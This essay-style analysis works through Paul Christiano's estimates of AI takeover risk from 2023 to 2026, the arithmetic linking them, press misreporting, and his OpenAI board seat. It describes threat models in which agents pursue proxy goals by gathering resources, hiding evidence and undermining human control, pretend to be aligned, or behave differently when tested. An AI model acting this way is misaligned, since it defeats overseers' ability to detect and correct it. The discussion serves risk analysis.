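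### What if nobody tried to prevent it?

A reader asked whether the post's numbers assumed that people would try to prevent disaster. Christiano said they did, and called them all-things-considered estimates. He put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% in the main estimate. If that neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he thought takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80–90%.

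On these numbers, the effort he expects people to make cuts the risk from the first generation of dangerous systems from 50% to 15%, a 70% reduction. That effort is hard to define exactly. Christiano admitted that "no effort" was not a fully coherent assumption, because a company that makes its product behave well in order to sell it is already doing something about the problem. In the world he imagined, AI developers sell systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce the law and win wars, but governments don't pass many new laws against AI.

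The reader who prompted these numbers saw a 95% or greater chance that things would go badly unless society changed radically, because building a very capable AI seems easier than aligning one. The reader later clarified that this was the chance of disaster if whatever measures people tried proved inadequate. That condition differs from nobody trying and already assumes much of the conclusion, so comparing 95% with 50% overstates the disagreement.

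They did still disagree about how hard the problem is. Christiano felt he had very little idea how real the danger of takeover was, and no argument had persuaded him that it was a very strong default. He listed some things nobody knew:

- whether AI systems will pretend to be aligned;
- whether a model that learns to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly;
- how much intellectual work AI systems will do for us before they are able to take over.

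He was equally unsympathetic to people who were confident the problem would be easy. But he said someone who was sure it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

### Why people might survive a takeover

According to Christiano, people's chances of surviving a takeover depend mainly on whether the AI systems care about them a little. Humans use a tiny share of the universe's resources, so an AI with even a slight concern for them could keep them alive with almost no effect on its other goals. He thought an AI could plausibly develop such concern by picking up some ordinary morality, or by ending up with complicated, messy values that include a little kindness. It might also be kind as part of an implicit bargain with distant civilisations, similar to the exchange of worlds in his 2018 essay.

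He had not thought deeply about the question. He said it matters whether the chance that everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he worked on, because a world run by AI systems that care very little about humans seemed "pretty bad for humans in expectation" anyway. Being bad in expectation is compatible with some takeovers turning out well, as he also argued in 2018. But he counted the full 22% as part of the irreversibly bad future, including any takeover by an AI that he might have called a good successor.

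### Putting the 22% and the 25% together

We can combine the takeover probability with the guess from the 2018 essay, although Christiano did not publish this calculation. Suppose that a takeover would lose all of the future's value if the AI's own flourishing were worth nothing, and that this flourishing recovers 25% of the loss. The expected cost of takeover is then

0.22 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.165,

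or 16.5% of the value of a future that goes well. With 0% and 90% recovered, near the two ends of the essay's range, takeover costs 22% and 2.2%.

The tenfold difference between those two results comes entirely from the moral question. Doubling the takeover probability, as Christiano suggested a confident pessimist might, only doubles the loss.

The rest of the 46% doesn't shrink in the same way, because those failures involve no unaligned AI whose flourishing could offset the loss. If we assume that they lose everything, which overstates the damage from milder dystopias, they add 24% to the expected loss. The total is then 40.5% if unaligned AI recovers a quarter of the value lost to takeover, and still 26.2% if it recovers nine-tenths. With a quarter recovered, takeover accounts for 16.5% of expected loss, only slightly more than the 15% from going wrong in some other way. A commenter on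 the post had noticed that Christiano rated these two risks as roughly comparable, and suggested that the second, more neglected risk might be a great opportunity if someone could find a way to reduce it. Another commenter was more doubtful, because this failure would probably come later, when plenty of superhuman AI labour was already available to work on it.

A quarter may be too high here. The essay's guess is about unaligned AI in general, but the 22% concerns AI systems that take control, and one respondent to Neyman saw taking control as evidence about a system's values. If we use Christiano's 2021 remark that a maximal failure would lose close to everything, the expected loss from takeover is closer to 22% than 16.5%.

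Like the essay, the calculation leaves out harm to people alive now. For someone who cares mainly about those people, the most relevant number in the post is the 20% chance that most people die, and that chance is the same however valuable an AI civilisation would be to itself.

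## The 2026 estimates: takeover within one year and within three

Christiano's 2023 probabilities cover what happens after powerful AI is built, whenever that is. In September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, he gave estimates for specific periods. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so 11 of the 15 percentage points fall in the second and third years. Like the main 2023 figures, these are all-things-considered estimates. As in 2023, he said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and didn't come from a precise or stable model.

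His first reason was that AI may soon do AI research without people. Each improvement in training would then give a company more and better automated researchers, which could find the next improvement. Diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power might stop this loop. Christiano thought the evidence was very uncertain, but that the loop might overcome both. If so, six months of full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed that this would produce superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast was several months to several years.

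The second reason was that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for success and pushing them to get as much reward as they can. An agent might learn to pursue a goal that is only correlated with reward, and it could do so by gathering resources, hiding evidence of its actions and undermining human control. Rapid progress would make alignment harder and the consequences of failure worse. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and he said most people could then die. He gave no probability for those deaths, so his 2023 estimate for takeover is the closest comparison for the 4% and 15%.

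### The coin flip and the 20%

In November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying, in what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, though he thought much of it would come later.

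He also said that if developers build AI as fast as possible, takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano hoped the real risk was lower because governments would slow development, and *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he doesn't expect companies to go as fast as they can. The coin flip is therefore a conditional estimate and doesn't replace September's 15%. He added that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, but that description might well fit a 15% chance of losing control of the world.

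Some press coverage misreported these figures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wrongly gave the timeframe for the coin flip as "the next year or so". The article also attributed to Christiano a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. That estimate belongs to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as Dellinger had reported four days earlier. It also covers more than takeover, because Shlegeris included collateral damage such as wars and released bioweapons.

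Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason for most people in the room to die. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", makes a stronger claim. A cause of death can be the most likely one even if its probability is below 50%, because it only has to be more likely than each other cause. Heart disease accounts for roughly a fifth of American deaths. If a share *p* of the audience dies because of AI and everyone else dies of the usual causes, AI kills more of them than heart disease once *p* exceeds 0.2 × (1 − *p*), or about 17%. That is below the 20% chance of mass death he gave in 2023, but above the 11% he gave for mass death through takeover.

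### Ten per cent within a year

A few days later, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

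His one-year figures of 4% and 10%, given two months apart, don't establish that his estimate rose by that much. He gave the later figure as a choice between 1% and 10%. The halfway point between those, measured by ratios, is about 3%, so his September figure of 4% was already closer to 10%. Still, he told Patel that the situation had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", so some of the increase is probably real. A risk of 10% a year for three years would total 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, well above September's 15% and well below the coin flip.

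Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists what changed Christiano's view. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also cited an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Christiano had already said in his September statement that recent incidents with misbehaving agents made the danger from reward training more than theoretical.

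METR's finding bears directly on Christiano's feedback loop. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration", and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

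It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will compound. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, became less comfortable with what people were inferring from them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. To the extent that it does, the feedback loop is weaker, because better AI doesn't automatically supply more computers.

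In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can finish with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Task length is measured by the time a human would need. At an 80% success rate, the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google found.

These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence is the default for 2027, but Christiano doesn't say it is. He gives it a one in three chance of arriving within the year if there is no slowdown. Lifland and colleagues go further, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting. He calls losing control of the future during 2027 a realistic possibility, "although unlikely",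 which is consistent with a 10% risk.

### How much of the change is about timing?

A probability for a fixed period mixes two questions: how soon superintelligence will come, and how likely it is to take over once it exists. Dividing the two figures from the interview separates them roughly:

0.10 / (1/3) = 0.30.

These figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year. This calculation, which is not Christiano's, assumes that only superintelligence could take over, that it would do so in the same year, and that both of his figures describe the same course of events. Changing the assumptions changes the result a lot, as these hypothetical variations show.

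| Assumption | Superintelligence within a year | Takeover by it within a year | Takeover if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures as Christiano gave them | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Weaker AI accounts for a fifth of the risk | 33% | 8% | 24% |
| An even chance that developers slow down enough to prevent superintelligence | 17% | 10% | 60% |
| September's 4% in place of the 10% | 33% | 4% | 12% |

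The possibility of a slowdown matters most. Christiano's one in three assumes that nobody slows down, while his 10% seems to allow for some slowing, because he contrasted it with a higher risk at full speed. If so, dividing the 10% by the one in three understates the danger of superintelligence itself. A figure nearer 60% also fits better with his September remark that he expects people to lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment. Counting takeovers that happen more than a year from now, by systems that arrive within the year, would raise the figure further.

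In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of takeover, averaged over every date at which powerful AI might arrive. The 30% applies only if superintelligence comes within a year, which would leave very little time to prepare. He could therefore have given the higher number without changing his view of how hard alignment is.

His timelines changed much more. In 2023 he told Patel that there was a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030, or about 2% a year if spread evenly. Multiplying that by his 22% risk of takeover after arrival gives roughly 0.5% a year. His 2026 one-year estimate of 10% is about twenty times higher. If the risk after arrival rose only from 22% to 30%, earlier arrival accounts for a factor of about 16 and greater danger for a factor of 1.4. If it rose to 60%, the factors are about 8 and 2.7. The milestones differ and the even spread is crude, but timing is the larger factor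 in both cases. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view without arithmetic, saying that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

Christiano's 2026 estimates give some reason to think that he also sees more danger once powerful AI arrives. In 2023 he gave a probability of about 50%, with no deadline, that AI built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it. In 2026 he gave about the same probability for a similar scenario, but within three years. If the fastest possible development had an 80% chance of producing powerful AI in that time, the risk once it arrived would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%. His answers vary so much from day to day that this increase is only weak evidence of a change in his view.

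Separating the questions also lets us apply the 30% to other people's forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Takeover risk by this route is then about 6% for Erdil and at least 15% for Kokotajlo. Even someone fairly sceptical about timing can end up with a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

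### Why takeover would be terrible even if people survived

In the first lecture, Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. He added that even if nobody died, takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

The 2018 essay instead emphasized what an AI would do with the universe. By that measure, a future under an AI with excellent goals could be worth nearly as much as one with aligned AI, even if the AI had seized power from everyone. By the lecture's standard, the takeover would still be terrible because humans would no longer decide their own future.

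The two positions are compatible. In the essay, people choose to hand control to a good successor after judging that it deserves it, and this is their last major decision. A takeover takes away both that decision and the chance to examine the successor first. The loss of sovereignty includes the loss of the option value he had stressed in 2018.

In his 2018 essay, Christiano insisted that caring about an AI's welfare doesn't commit us to giving it power. An advocate for AI systems could ask why self-determination should count so heavily for humans in the lecture's argument. One answer is option value. Another is that, unlike an AI that nobody has built, people living now have plans and institutions that a takeover would override.

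### Slowing down, and sitting on the board

Christiano's estimates depend heavily on whether developers can stop when they see danger, and he doubts that they can. Constantin reports that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company paused for safety, a rival country could steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, while they fix their security, which he thinks would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. Gibbs reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) that Christiano told his Toronto audience "we should probably slow down immediately", by which he meant not training bigger and smarter models. He also warned that AI systems can recognise when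 someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so developers might not see the danger in time.

Dellinger and Wilkins asked why someone who believes this sits on OpenAI's board. Dellinger thought it fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight, and Wilkins argued that his actions undermine his position. Dellinger also pointed out that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and that urgency helps them do so. Christiano runs such a nonprofit. That incentive is a reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't show whether 10% is too high, and a seat on OpenAI's board could just as easily tempt him to play the danger down.

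Christiano gave his reasons in the September statement. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well. He thought reaching an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, but that developers could do a lot on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

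This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency. If the risk depends on what a few companies do, someone who thinks it is high has good reason to seek influence inside one of them. But this answer holds only if the committee can change what OpenAI does, and his presence might reassure the public even if it can't. Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. In the November interview he spoke as a private citizen and didn't report the board's views. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admitted that few people share his view. Constantin notes that he didn't say where anyone at either company stands.
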